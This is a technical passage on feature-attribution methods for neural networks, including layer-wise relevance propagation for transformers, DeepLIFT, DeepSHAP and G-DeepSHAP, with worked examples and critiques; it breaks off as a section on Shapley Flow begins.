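The softmax rule from Achtibat and colleagues does not conserve relevance as it passes from the attention weights back to the scores. Suppose the scores are 2 and 0, so the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the weights have relevance 1 and 0. The scores then receive 0.24 and 0, and the remaining 0.76 goes to what Achtibat and colleagues call a hidden bias. They argue that part of the softmax output comes from no input, because the softmax of N zeros is 1/N for each. They follow Bach and colleagues in counting relevance assigned to a bias as preserved, and they report that most attempts to force strict conservation here can cause severe numerical instability.

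The leak is defensible, but the way the rule splits the total between the two scores is less so. The softmax depends only on the difference between scores, so 10 and 8 give the same weights as 2 and 0. For 10 and 8, the rule assigns 1.19 and −0.95. The total is still 0.24, but adding 8 to both scores has changed the individual values without changing the weights.

**Products.** For a product of N activations, each factor receives 1/N of the relevance. Achtibat and colleagues derive this in two ways. The Shapley value with a zero reference gives the whole product to whichever factor is switched on last, and each factor is last equally often. A Taylor expansion of x₁x₂ at the actual point gives each factor a term of x₁x₂, which is twice too much in total, and spreading the correction evenly leaves each with half. Combined with the epsilon rule, this gives a rule for the attention output Oⱼₚ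 = Σᵢ AⱼᵢVᵢₚ, where A holds the attention weights and V the values:

R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ AⱼᵢVᵢₚ / (2Oⱼₚ + ε) · R(Oⱼₚ)

The value Vᵢₚ receives the same terms, summed over j instead of p. The product rule conserves relevance except for the small amount that ε absorbs. The equal split is a convention because it depends on using zero as the reference. Zero is an odd reference for an attention weight, since softmax weights are always positive. A weight of 1/N for each of N tokens would be at least as natural.

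The method passes relevance through LayerNorm's division unchanged and uses the epsilon rule for mean subtraction. Achtibat and colleagues derive the unchanged pass from a Taylor expansion at zero, whereas Ali and colleagues had simply held the divisor constant. The derivation gives the rule little independent support. At zero the divisor is √ε, so with ε = 10⁻⁶ the expansion predicts outputs of 1,000xⱼ, while the true output at a variance of 1 is about xⱼ. The rule follows only if one discards this error or assigns it back to the input. Sixt and Landgraf's objection to distant root points fully applies here.

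### Dividing a sum

A skip connection computes h = hₛ + hₘ, where hₛ comes from the skip and hₘ from the block. This is a weighted sum with both weights equal to 1, so LRP-0 could divide the relevance in proportion to the two terms. Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, consider two other splits for the image network ResNet50. Symmetric splitting gives each branch half. Ratio-based splitting, their preferred rule, uses absolute values:

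Rₛ = R |hₛ| / (|hₛ| + |hₘ|), Rₘ = R |hₘ| / (|hₛ| + |hₘ|)

Suppose the skip contributes 4 and the block −3, and the relevance is 1:

| Split | Skip | Block |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 4 | −3 |
| Symmetric | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ratio-based | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| All to the block | 0 | 1 |

Each row conserves the total exactly. The ratio-based rule avoids the large cancelling numbers of LRP-0, but it gives the block positive credit for lowering the sum. It divides relevance between the two terms by absolute value, a method Bach and colleagues used as a cautionary example. Otsuki and colleagues checked conservation on 100 images at three depths of the network, and the sums matched the predicted probability precisely. Since they also use z-plus for linear layers and pass relevance unchanged through ReLUs and batch normalization, this checks that the code works but doesn't test the quality of the explanation.

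*Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (2026), a study of a weather model, splits relevance equally between the branches at skip connections, passes it unchanged through LayerNorm, and sets the stabilizer in its epsilon rule to 0.25. The stated aim is to conserve relevance, but that stabilizer removes a fifth of the relevance of any unit whose summed input has an absolute value of 1.

The same problem of dividing a sum occurs at the bottom of a transformer. Many transformers add a position vector Pᵢ to each token's embedding Eᵢ, the vector that represents the token itself. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, give the position its share by the epsilon rule:

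R(Pᵢ) = Pᵢ / (Pᵢ + Eᵢ + ε) · R(Pᵢ + Eᵢ)

They prove that a map that includes only the embeddings' share violates conservation. In three sizes of the vision transformer DeiT, the positions accounted for 9 to 22 percent of the relevance. Whether this share counts as lost relevance depends on how the input is defined. Ali and colleagues had used the sum Pᵢ + Eᵢ as the input, so their totals already included the positions' share.

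Other transformers encode positions inside every attention layer. Rotary encoding, which the LLaMA language models use, multiplies each query and key by a rotation matrix that depends on the token's position. Bakish and colleagues use the equal-split rule to assign these matrices half the relevance of the rotated queries and keys, rather than treating them as fixed weights that receive none. They collect this relevance separately at each layer. Their proof that this conserves the total assumes that the underlying rules also conserve it, which isn't true of AttnLRP's softmax rule. Their final map also drops negative relevance before summing over layers and dimensions, so it does not in general sum to the output.

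For ALiBi, an encoding that adjusts the attention scores by a multiple of the distance i − j, the printed rule gives positions i and j shares of i/(i − j) and j/(i − j). At positions 5 and 3, these shares are 2.5 and 1.5, which sum to 4. Conservation requires them to sum to 1, so the second share needs a minus sign.

Bakish and colleagues show what the older rules miss by constructing a one-layer model whose output depends only on token order. Its query, key and value weights are all zero, leaving only a bias and the ALiBi term. The older rules assign zero relevance to every token, while the new ones assign relevance to the positions.

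### What raised the scores

These papers evaluate their rules mainly with perturbation tests. One version starts from an empty input, adds tokens from most to least relevant, and measures the area under the correct class's probability curve. Another removes the least relevant tokens first and measures how much the output changes. For images, the insertion-deletion score is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve.

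All these tests use only the order of the credits. Multiplying every gradient × input credit by output/total makes the method complete, but if that factor is positive, the order stays the same and so does every score. A correct total therefore cannot raise a score by itself. The local rules can still raise scores if leaks differ between paths and distort the proportions between credits, because the rules then change those proportions.

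Ali and colleagues tested each rule separately. These are their scores for adding the most relevant inputs first, on SST-2, the longer film reviews of IMDB, and MNIST:

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.942 |
| Attention rule only | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.942 |
| LayerNorm rule only | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.947 |
| Both rules | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.948 |

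Using both rules gave the best result on all nine datasets, in both this test and the removal test. The LayerNorm rule brought most of the gain in the first test, while the attention rule alone slightly lowered the score on IMDB. On MNIST, the totals of gradient × input moved in almost the opposite direction to the output, yet its ranking scored within 0.006 of the best. So although repairing LayerNorm clearly helped on text, a method can get the total badly wrong and still produce a nearly equal ranking.

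The evidence from ResNet50 is weaker. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Otsuki and colleagues report an insertion-deletion score of 0.545, compared with 0.371 for Grad-CAM (a method that weights a late layer's activations by gradients) and 0.011 for earlier relevance propagation. On a set of bird photographs, their score is 0.582, compared with 0.457 for the best alternative. But they tested four combinations of splitting rule and treatment of skip connections that leave their input unchanged. All four conserve relevance, and their scores range only from 0.510 to 0.545.

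A larger gain came from a final step that rounds the pixel credits to eight levels, which raised the score from 0.376 to 0.510 in a separate test. Rounding can create ties between pixels but never reverses their order, so the entire gain of 0.134 must depend on the order in which the test processes tied pixels. The gain is unrelated to conservation, and the rounded credits no longer sum to the output. Without rounding, the tested variant is about level with Grad-CAM.

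On LLaMA 2-7B fine-tuned on IMDB, Bakish and colleagues' method raised the area under the activation curve from AttnLRP's 0.779 to 0.796 and lowered the error measure for the same test from 7.63 to 6.52. On LLaMA 3-8B without fine-tuning, the area rose from 0.365 to 0.377 for multiple-choice questions and from 0.559 to 0.562 for next-token prediction. On DeiT, the method scored about 4 points higher on average when the least relevant patches were removed first, but it scored worse in half the cases when the most relevant were removed first. Bakish and colleagues also report a 51 percent reduction in error for a small LLaMA model, but that figure is for the variant that uses positions alone. Their scores of 8.07 and 4.92 imply a 39 percent reduction for the combined method.

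Collecting only positive relevance at each layer seems to matter more than restoring the total. When Bakish and colleagues removed this step on LLaMA 2-7B, the activation score fell to 0.759, below AttnLRP's, and three of the four scores were worse than AttnLRP's. Collecting positional relevance helped once they discarded its negative part, although discarding it departs from conservation.

Achtibat and colleagues ran perturbation tests on a vision transformer and LLaMA 2-7B. For Mixtral 8x7B and Flan-T5-XL, they used accuracy and overlap scores to assess how plausible the explanations were on SQuAD v2, a question-answering dataset. They report that AttnLRP beat the alternatives by a large margin. They also used relevance at hidden units to find influential neurons. In one example, disabling a neuron linked to cold places and activating others changed the generated word "Arctic" to "Desert"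 or "Candy Store".

### Regrouped products and a bypassed softmax

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares relevance with leave-one-out effects, which are ablation effects measured by removing one token or pixel at a time. It first proves that AttnLRP's product rule violates implementation invariance. For example, the function f = x₁x₂x₃ equals 24 at (2, 3, 4), and a network can compute it as (x₁x₂)x₃ or as x₁(x₂x₃).

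- In the first network, the outer product gives 12 to x₃ and 12 to the pair x₁x₂, which splits into 6 and 6. The credits are 6, 6 and 12.
- In the second, x₁ receives 12 and the other two receive 6 each. The credits are 12, 6 and 6.

Both sets sum to 24, and every step conserves relevance. The function and its derivatives are the same in both networks, so the difference must come from the brackets. Setting any factor to zero makes the product zero, so each leave-one-out effect is 24. These effects sum to 72, so no method that conserves relevance could match them here. If the three-way product were treated as a single operation, Achtibat and colleagues' general formula would give 8 to each input. This would remove the discrepancy, but it requires deciding what counts as one operation.

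You et al. then tested regrouping on a trained network. Linear attention omits the softmax, so a network can multiply queries, keys and values in either order. They built two networks with the same weights, one for each order, and both were 85 percent accurate on MNIST images reduced to 14 × 14 pixels. AttnLRP's credits in the two networks correlated at only 0.79 with each other, and at 0.07 and −0.07 with the leave-one-out effects. Integrated gradients gave identical credits in both networks, as its definition guarantees, but these also failed to match the effects, with a correlation of −0.37.

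The softmax between the two products in standard attention prevents this regrouping. You et al. infer that standard attention may violate invariance in other ways, but they don't demonstrate a case.

The second result concerns the softmax rule, which You and colleagues doubt for two reasons. Equal scores produce equal nonzero weights even when no token supplied any evidence, so relevance can spread by default. And if the scores are large but similar, the slope at the actual scores is a poor guide to what happens when a token is removed. To test this, they compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, their name for the method of Ali and colleagues, which sends all relevance through the values. They used BERT-base, a 12-layer language model, fine-tuned separately on SST and IMDB. They removed tokens by masking them and measured the change in the output score.

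| Method | SST, correlation | SST, removal score | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

The correlation is with the leave-one-out effects. The removal score compares removing the least relevant tokens first with removing the most relevant first, and a higher score is better.

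Bypassing the softmax more than doubled the correlation on SST but made almost no difference on IMDB, which You and colleagues think may be due to more correlated features in longer texts. They also bypassed the softmax in one layer at a time and in growing groups of layers. The middle and later layers gave the largest gains, and the single-layer gains on SST peaked near layers 6 and 10.

Restored conservation probably doesn't explain the SST result, because correlation, like the perturbation tests, doesn't change when all attributions are multiplied by the same positive number. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the softmax, because CP-LRP drops both the softmax rule and the half-share for the attention weights. You and colleagues acknowledge that the gap includes both effects.

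The table also gives reason not to rely on a single measure. Leave-one-out effects themselves have a lower removal score than both relevance methods, and on IMDB the gap is large. Tokens with the largest effects when removed alone need not be the best ones to remove together. A method can therefore improve on one measure and fall behind on the other, as CP-LRP does on SST. You and colleagues add that masking may produce inputs unlike those the model was trained on, and that BERT was the only full transformer they tested.

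### Later rules and other architectures

Recent methods still differ on whether relevance should enter the attention weights. *Playing the network backward* (2026) groups DAVE, another 2026 method, with the method of Ali and colleagues because both hold the attention weights and LayerNorm statistics fixed. *HiLRP* (2026) applies CP-LRP to several families of vision transformer. It also guards against relevance loss in normalization layers and treats operations that reduce an image's resolution as one linear map.

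You et al. suggest propagating relevance through larger attention blocks, so that the grouping inside a block no longer matters. *LIG* (2026) does something similar. It applies integrated gradients to whole modules of a transformer, such as an attention block or a full layer, and divides each credit by the module's total change so that the shares sum to one. Because completeness holds at the module boundaries, the operations inside don't each need a conserving rule. The result still depends on the choice of boundaries and the reference for each module, and the shares become unstable if the total change is close to zero.

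Mixture-of-experts models raise the same choices as attention. They send each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts, and multiply each expert's output by a weight from a router. Achtibat and colleagues included Mixtral, one such model, because routing combines softmax with products. Splitting relevance equally would send half of each expert's relevance to the router's weight, while treating the weight as a constant would leave it all with the expert. Selective state-space models such as Mamba process tokens in order and multiply a running state by factors computed from the input, so an attribution method must also divide relevance between the terms of these products. Bakish and colleagues cite MambaLRP, a 2024 method, as the relevance approach for this family.

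*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) tries to avoid a new derivation for each architecture. Its method, DynamicLRP, works on the graph of elementary operations that a software library records to compute derivatives, and it processes each node only after all the relevance from above has arrived. Using the recorded graph makes the procedure more general, but the graph also fixes how the factors in every product are grouped, and the result of the equal split depends on that grouping.

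## DeepLIFT: multipliers that chain differences from a reference

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output itself, so each bias must either receive a share or have its share reassigned. DeepLIFT divides the change in the output between a reference input and the actual input. A bias is the same in both runs, so it cancels and receives no credit. Shrikumar and colleagues also used differences because a derivative can vanish or jump at inputs where the output behaves normally.

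### Saturation and thresholds

Their first example is a network whose output saturates:

- h = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)
- y = 1 − h

The output y rises with x₁ + x₂ until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. At (1, 1) both derivatives are zero, so gradient × input credits neither input. One-at-a-time ablation also credits neither, as with the logical OR. Yet moving both inputs from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1, and DeepLIFT is designed to explain that rise.

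The second example is the ReLU with a bias of −10, where the gradient × input credit for x is too large and jumps at the threshold. As x increases from 9.99 to 10.01, this credit jumps from 0 to 10.01, while the output rises only from 0 to 0.01. With a reference of 0, DeepLIFT's credit for x also rises by 0.01.

How much saturation and thresholds matter depends on the network. Integrated gradients avoids both problems, but Shrikumar and colleagues found that it performed about as well as gradient × input on a handwritten-digit classifier. They take this as a sign that the two problems seldom cause trouble on that dataset.

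### The multiplier and its chain rule

Write Δ for the actual value of a unit minus its reference value. The analyst chooses only the reference input, and running the network on it supplies the reference values of all hidden units. Let x₁, …, xₙ be a set of units that suffices to compute a later unit t, and write C(xᵢ, t) for the credit that the change in xᵢ receives for the change in t. DeepLIFT requires

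Σᵢ C(xᵢ, t) = Δt

Shrikumar and colleagues call this **summation-to-delta**. It is completeness relative to a reference, applied to hidden layers as well as to the network's inputs. The **multiplier** is the credit per unit of change:

m(xᵢ, t) = C(xᵢ, t) / Δxᵢ

A derivative is the same kind of ratio for an infinitesimal change. To go through a hidden layer y₁, y₂, … to an output z, DeepLIFT combines multipliers as one would combine derivatives:

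**m(xᵢ, z) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ, yⱼ) m(yⱼ, z)**

To show that this preserves the total, multiply both sides by Δxᵢ, sum over i and swap the order of summation:

Σᵢ Δxᵢ m(xᵢ, z) = Σⱼ m(yⱼ, z) Σᵢ Δxᵢ m(xᵢ, yⱼ) = Σⱼ m(yⱼ, z) Δyⱼ = Δz

The second equality uses summation-to-delta between the inputs and each yⱼ, and the third uses it between the hidden layer and z. Repeating the argument extends the result to any number of layers. The argument also shows that DeepLIFT conserves credit locally, since the credit assigned to each hidden unit yⱼ, m(yⱼ, z) Δyⱼ, equals the total credit its inputs receive through it.

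Unlike the chain rule of calculus, this chain rule is a definition. The derivative of a composite function is defined independently as a limit, which one can compute without knowing the layers, and the calculus chain rule is a theorem because it recovers that limit. A multiplier that spans several layers has no independent definition. Shrikumar and colleagues define it by the formula above and prove only that this definition agrees with the total.

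With a single input, summation-to-delta alone determines that the multiplier is Δz/Δx, whatever the hidden layers look like, so chaining must give that value. With two or more inputs, summation-to-delta fixes only the total, and how credit is divided among the inputs depends on the rules for individual units.

A DeepLIFT score also depends on the reference. Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to choose one by asking what they want to measure differences against. For handwritten digits, they use a black image because the background is black. For DNA, they use either the typical frequencies of the four letters at every position or an average over shuffled copies of the sequence.

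### The Linear and Rescale rules

The **Linear rule** applies to weighted sums. If y = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, then Δy = Σᵢ wᵢΔxᵢ, and the multiplier for xᵢ is its weight wᵢ.

The **Rescale rule** covers functions of one variable, such as the ReLU. Since there is only one input, summation-to-delta leaves no choice:

m(x, y) = Δy / Δx

If Δx is close to zero, DeepLIFT uses the derivative instead, which is the limit of this ratio.

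In the saturating network, with a reference of (0, 0), the argument of the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and its output h falls from 1 to 0. The ReLU's multiplier is therefore (−1)/(−2) = ½, although its derivative is zero. The multipliers along the path from x₁ to y are −1, ½ and −1, whose product is ½, and those along the path from x₂ are the same. Each input receives ½, and the two attributions add up to the full rise of 1 in y.

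Ancona and colleagues prove that DeepLIFT with these two rules is an ordinary gradient calculation with one substitution. Wherever the calculation would use the derivative of a nonlinear function f, it uses the average slope between the reference argument z′ and the actual argument z:

g(z) = (f(z) − f(z′)) / (z − z′)

The credit of input i is then Δxᵢ times a sum over all paths from i to the output, where each path contributes the product of its weights and average slopes. Software that already computes gradients can therefore compute DeepLIFT by overriding the derivatives of the nonlinear functions. Captum, a library of attribution methods, follows this formulation and supports only the Rescale rule. For operations with one input, it replaces the derivative with the change in output divided by the change in input. Captum's *deep lift* documentation gives 10⁻¹⁰ as the default threshold above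 which a change counts as significant.

The same rewriting shows how DeepLIFT differs from layer-wise relevance propagation. Ancona and colleagues prove that the epsilon rule corresponds to g(z) = f(z)/z, which is equivalent to setting every unit's reference value to zero. A zero input produces the same references only if the network has no biases and f(0) = 0. The sigmoid function fails the second condition because it equals ½ at zero. At z = 0.01, f(z)/z is about 50, while the average slope from a reference of 0 is about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule gave meaningless attributions on networks with sigmoids, and they suspect such large ratios were the cause.

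A sigmoid at the output limits the total credit that DeepLIFT can divide among the inputs. Suppose the output is the sigmoid of x₁ + x₂ and the reference is (0, 0). At (50, 0), the output rises from 0.5 to nearly 1, and x₁ gets a credit of about 0.5. At (100, 100), the output rises by almost the same amount, so each input gets about 0.25, although x₁ has doubled. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore assign credit for the sum that enters the sigmoid instead of for the sigmoid's output. For a softmax over several classes, they also subtract each input's average credit across all classes from its credit for each class, because adding the same constant to every class score doesn't change the probabilities.

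### RevealCancel and the minimum

The Rescale rule uses only the net change in a unit's argument, so it can miss the influence of an input that cancels another. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with the network for the minimum of two inputs, x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with a reference of (0, 0). At (3, 1) the argument of the ReLU is 2, with 3 from x₁ and −1 from x₂. The ReLU's output is also 2, so its multiplier is 1 and the contributions pass through unchanged. The network subtracts this output from x₁, so x₁ ends up with a contribution of 3 − 3 = 0, and x₂, the smaller input, gets 0 − (−1) = 1, which is the whole output.

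Their objection is that x₂'s contribution to the ReLU would have been 0 if x₁ had been 0, because there would have been nothing to cancel. The **RevealCancel rule** takes this into account by separating the positive contributions to a unit's argument, which sum to Δz⁺, from the negative ones, which sum to Δz⁻. It then averages the effect of each group over the two possible orders of adding them:

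Δy⁺ = ½ [f(z′ + Δz⁺) − f(z′)] + ½ [f(z′ + Δz⁻ + Δz⁺) − f(z′ + Δz⁻)]

Δy⁻ = ½ [f(z′ + Δz⁻) − f(z′)] + ½ [f(z′ + Δz⁺ + Δz⁻) − f(z′ + Δz⁺)]

These are the Shapley values of the two groups. Adding the two lines gives f(z′ + Δz⁺ + Δz⁻) − f(z′) = Δy, so the rule preserves the total. The multipliers are Δy⁺/Δz⁺ for the positive group and Δy⁻/Δz⁻ for the negative group.

For the minimum at (3, 1), Δz⁺ = 3 and Δz⁻ = −1. Adding the positive group first raises the ReLU's output by 3, and adding it second raises it by 2, so the average is Δy⁺ = 2.5. The negative group has no effect if it comes first and lowers the output by 1 if it comes second, so the average is Δy⁻ = −0.5.

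| Rule | Credit for the ReLU: x₁ | Credit for the ReLU: x₂ | Credit for the minimum: x₁ | Credit for the minimum: x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale | 3 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| RevealCancel | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

RevealCancel gives each input half of the minimum, regardless of which input is smaller, and this matches the Shapley value of the whole network. The same chain rule produced both rows of the table, and both satisfy summation-to-delta at every step.

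DeepLIFT carries the distinction through a network by splitting the change in every unit into a positive and a negative part, each with its own multiplier. The two parts can cancel exactly, leaving no net change in the unit. A multiplier of zero would then satisfy summation-to-delta, but it would erase the credit due to the parts. In this case, the Linear rule passes half of the weight to each of the positive and negative parts of the next unit's change.

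This sensitivity to cancellation has a drawback. Suppose a ReLU with no bias and a reference of zero receives contributions of 3 and −4. Its output stays at 0, so the Rescale rule passes no credit back. RevealCancel passes back credits of 1.5 and −1.5, each scaled by the multiplier from the layer above. Shrikumar and colleagues prefer Rescale if activity below the threshold is only noise. In some networks, RevealCancel even credits an input that has no effect on the output.

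Shrikumar and colleagues generated DNA sequences of 200 letters, inserted short patterns that the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind to, and trained a network to detect each pattern and the presence of both. Detecting both resembles taking a minimum, since neither pattern alone is enough. On sequences with both patterns, the Rescale rule, gradient × input and integrated gradients occasionally gave strong TAL1 matches zero or negative credit. Using RevealCancel in the final, fully connected layer corrected this. Using it in the convolutional layers as well added noise, which the researchers attribute to units that had not detected a pattern.

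On handwritten digits, however, using RevealCancel throughout the network worked best. The test was to choose up to 157 pixels, a fifth of the image, to erase in order to turn one digit into another. On 1,000 images, RevealCancel outperformed the other backward methods, and replacing it with Rescale in various layers made the results worse.

### Products and maxima

The proof of the chain rule requires summation-to-delta at every step, but DeepLIFT's three rules don't cover a step that multiplies two activations. Ancona and colleagues show what happens if one uses their modified gradient anyway and leaves the ordinary derivative in place for the product. Their example is

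ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂)

At (3, 2), with a reference of (0, 0), both ReLUs rise from 0 to 2, so the output rises from 0 to 4. The average slope of the first ReLU is 2/3, because its argument moved from −1 to 2, and the average slope of the second is 1. The derivative of a product with respect to one factor is the other factor, which is 2 in both cases. The credits are therefore:

- 3 × 2/3 × 2 = 4 for x₁
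- 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 for x₂

They sum to 8, twice the change in the output. Gradient × input also doubles the plain product x₁x₂, so the threshold in the first factor doesn't cause the doubling. Ancona and colleagues also found that DeepLIFT gave no meaningful results on recurrent networks whose gates multiply activations, whereas integrated gradients' attributions still sum to the change in the output on such functions.

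The loss of completeness comes from the missing rule for products, so a suitable rule repairs it. For factors a and b with reference values a′ and b′,

ab − a′b′ = Δa · (b + b′)/2 + Δb · (a + a′)/2

The multiplier for each factor is the average of the other factor's two values. In the example, this gives credits of 2 and 2, which sum to the required 4. If both reference values are zero, this rule reduces to the equal split that AttnLRP uses. Integrated gradients divides the same 4 into 8/3 and 4/3, so here too more than one split gives the correct total.

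Max-pooling layers in image networks, which keep only the largest value in each small region, cause a similar difficulty. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, point out that the largest value is usually in different positions for the actual input and the reference. Suppose a region holds 5 and 1 in the actual input and 0 and 4 in the reference. The maximum rises by 1, from 4 to 5, but a method that follows the derivative uses only the first position, where the change is 5. Their software can treat the layer as an average instead, but the attributions then describe a different operation from the one the network performs.

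### From DeepLIFT to DeepSHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed a general way to derive multiplier rules. Their method, DeepSHAP, computes Shapley values for each small component of the network, divides them by the changes in that component's inputs to get multipliers, and then applies DeepLIFT's chain rule. These Shapley values are easy to compute exactly for weighted sums, functions of one variable and maxima.

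To illustrate the maximum, Lundberg and Lee describe three men who together earn $1 for each question their best scorer answered correctly. They answered 5, 4 and 0 correctly, so the group earns $5. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, because the first two men split the $4 that either could have earned alone and the first also gets the extra dollar. When 52 people were asked to divide the money, their answers were much closer to the Shapley values than to DeepLIFT's credits. This supports the Shapley values as a fair division, though it isn't evidence about how any network works.

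Lundberg and Lee took the average input as the reference. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, argue for computing credits against many references separately and averaging the results. The two procedures can differ even in the total credit they assign. For example, suppose a single ReLU has an actual input of 3 and references of −2 and 2. The output changes by 3 from the first reference and by 1 from the second, an average of 2, but it changes by 3 from the average reference of 0. For a linear model, the two procedures give the same result.

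Averaging over references also reduces dependence on one arbitrary image. A pixel gets no direct credit if it doesn't differ from its reference, so a black reference gives black pixels little credit even if the object is black. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in a network trained on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs. When they averaged over 1,000 random training images, the dark pixels received much more credit.

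tangermeme's *Tutorial A3 Deep LIFT SHAP* describes a tool for DNA models that also averages attributions in this way, over shuffled copies of the sequence. Koenen and Wright apply the averaged version to a model of daily bicycle rentals. For a day with 2,994 predicted rentals, the attributions sum to −1,416, which is that prediction minus the average prediction for the reference days.

### Passing credit between different models

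The chain rule needs only credits that sum correctly at each step, so the steps don't have to be layers of one network. Chen and colleagues extend it to a series of models in which each model's outputs are inputs to the next. For example, a bank's model might use a credit score from another company's model. Suppose an applicant's score is 700 and the reference applicant's is 640, and the bank's model gives the score a credit of 6. The credit company attributes 45 points of the 60-point difference to payment history and 15 to low debt. Chaining multiplies each by 6/60, so payment history receives 4.5 and low debt 1.5.

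In general, let the models be h₁, …, hₖ, where hₖ produces the final output. For one reference, let Δᵢ be the vector of changes in the outputs of hᵢ. Let Φᵢ be the matrix of credits within hᵢ, with one row for each input and one column for each output, so that each column sums to the change in that output. The credits ψᵢ of the inputs to hᵢ for the final output are then:

- ψₖ = Φₖ
- ψᵢ = Φᵢ (ψᵢ₊₁ ⊘ Δᵢ) for i = k − 1, …, 1

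The symbol ⊘ means element-by-element division, so ψᵢ₊₁ ⊘ Δᵢ is a vector of multipliers. This is DeepLIFT's chain rule applied to whole models instead of layers. Chen and colleagues call it the generalized rescale rule, and they call the full method, which averages over references, G-DeepSHAP. For Φᵢ, they use DeepLIFT's Rescale rule for neural networks and exact Shapley values for linear models and decision trees.

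The totals match at every stage. Each column of Φᵢ sums to an element of Δᵢ, which cancels the division:

Σₐ ψᵢ[a] = Σᵦ Δᵢ[b] · ψᵢ₊₁[b] / Δᵢ[b] = Σᵦ ψᵢ₊₁[b]

If an element of Δᵢ is zero, Chen and colleagues set the ratio to zero. This preserves the total only if the corresponding credit in ψᵢ₊₁ is also zero. The Shapley value guarantees this, because replacing a value with an identical one doesn't change the output.

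However, the convention can give inputs zero attribution when their effects cancel. Suppose the first model computes y = x₁ − x₂ and the second computes 2y. y is 0 at both the input (1, 1) and the reference (0, 0), so both inputs receive 0. The Shapley values of the pipeline are 2 and −2, and DeepLIFT's Linear rule would give these values, because its multipliers are the weights whether or not y changes. This is an exception to Chen and colleagues' claim that their rule gives exact Shapley values if every model is linear. The exception matters little for scores that vary continuously, but decision trees have only finitely many possible outputs, so their output matches the reference output more often.

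Chen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated lending pipeline built from HELOC, a dataset of credit applicants. They divided its 22 features among a fraud score, a credit score and a bank. Gradient-boosted trees (sums of many small decision trees) computed the fraud score and a neural network computed the credit score. A second set of boosted trees combined both scores with the bank's features. They explained the predictions for 1,000 applicants against 100 references, then replaced the five features with the largest positive or negative attributions and measured how much the prediction changed.

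G-DeepSHAP performed about as well as KernelSHAP and IME, which estimate the whole pipeline's Shapley values by sampling, and was several orders of magnitude faster. It was also faster and much more accurate than LIME, which fits a simple model around each prediction. In a second test, a neural network extracted features from images of digits, and boosted trees used them to recognize zeros with 99.8 percent accuracy. When the top 10 percent of pixels were ablated, G-DeepSHAP did better than KernelSHAP and LIME and about as well as IME, in roughly a tenth of the time or less. Like other perturbation tests, these measure how well the features are ranked, not whether their attributions add up to the right total.

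Chaining also lets the companies in the lending example keep their models private. KernelSHAP, IME and LIME need to run the whole pipeline, which competing companies may refuse to share. With the generalized rule, the bank sends each company the attribution for its score, and the company divides that attribution among its own features. The bank and the companies must all use the same reference applicants, or the differences in the denominators won't match.

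### Why exact parts give an approximate whole

Chaining exact Shapley values does not in general produce the Shapley values of the pipeline. Suppose the first model adds two inputs and the second applies ReLU(y − 3) to the sum y. At (4, 1), with a reference of (0, 0), y rises from 0 to 5 and the output rises from 0 to 2. The multiplier of the second model is 2/5, so the inputs receive 1.6 and 0.4. The Shapley values of the whole pipeline are 1.5 and 0.5, because the output is 1 with only x₁ switched on, 0 with only x₂, and 2 with both.

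The attributions for each model are exact, and both answers sum to 2. The error comes from how the chain rule combines the two models' attributions. The second model's credit depends only on its output at the endpoints, y = 0 and y = 5, and the chain rule assumes that each part of the change in y had a proportional effect. The Shapley value also depends on the outputs at y = 4 and y = 1, where only one input has changed, and the chain never computes those outputs. Lundberg and Lee therefore call the last step of DeepSHAP a linear approximation.

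Chen and colleagues also describe DeepLIFT's rules in terms of Shapley values. Rescale treats all of a unit's inputs as one group, computes the group's exact Shapley value and divides it among the inputs in proportion to their contributions. RevealCancel does this with two groups, one for each sign. Two groups are enough for the minimum, but not for the last example, where both contributions are positive and so fall into one group, and RevealCancel again gives 1.6 and 0.4. More groups would bring the credits closer to the true values, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of groups.

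Chen and colleagues accept this bias in exchange for speed, and note that the method may also give different credits to two networks that compute the same function. They recommend it for debugging and for finding patterns to study further. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest running an exact method to completion or using a model simple enough to interpret directly, although neither is possible when companies keep their parts of a pipeline private.

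## Shapley Flow: credit on the edges of a causal graph

Wang and colleagues' Shapley Flow avoids DeepSHAP's approximation by rerunning the system after every partial change. It assigns credit to the edges of the causal graph because assigning credit to nodes is problematic when one input causes another.

### Why credit on nodes falls short

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among n players. Let ν(S) be the payoff that a set S of players obtains. Player i receives

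φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [ν(S ∪ {i}) − ν(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. The weight is the share of the n! possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For attribution, the players are inputs, and ν(S) is the output after one switches the inputs in S from their reference values to their actual values.

This definition doesn't settle what happens to an input's effects when one switches it. Wang and colleagues use an example adapted from Judea Pearl's work on causality. The season affects whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on, and both of these affect whether the pavement is wet. A model receives all four variables and predicts whether the pavement is slippery, but its formula uses only the sprinkler and the wetness. There are at least three ways to proceed:

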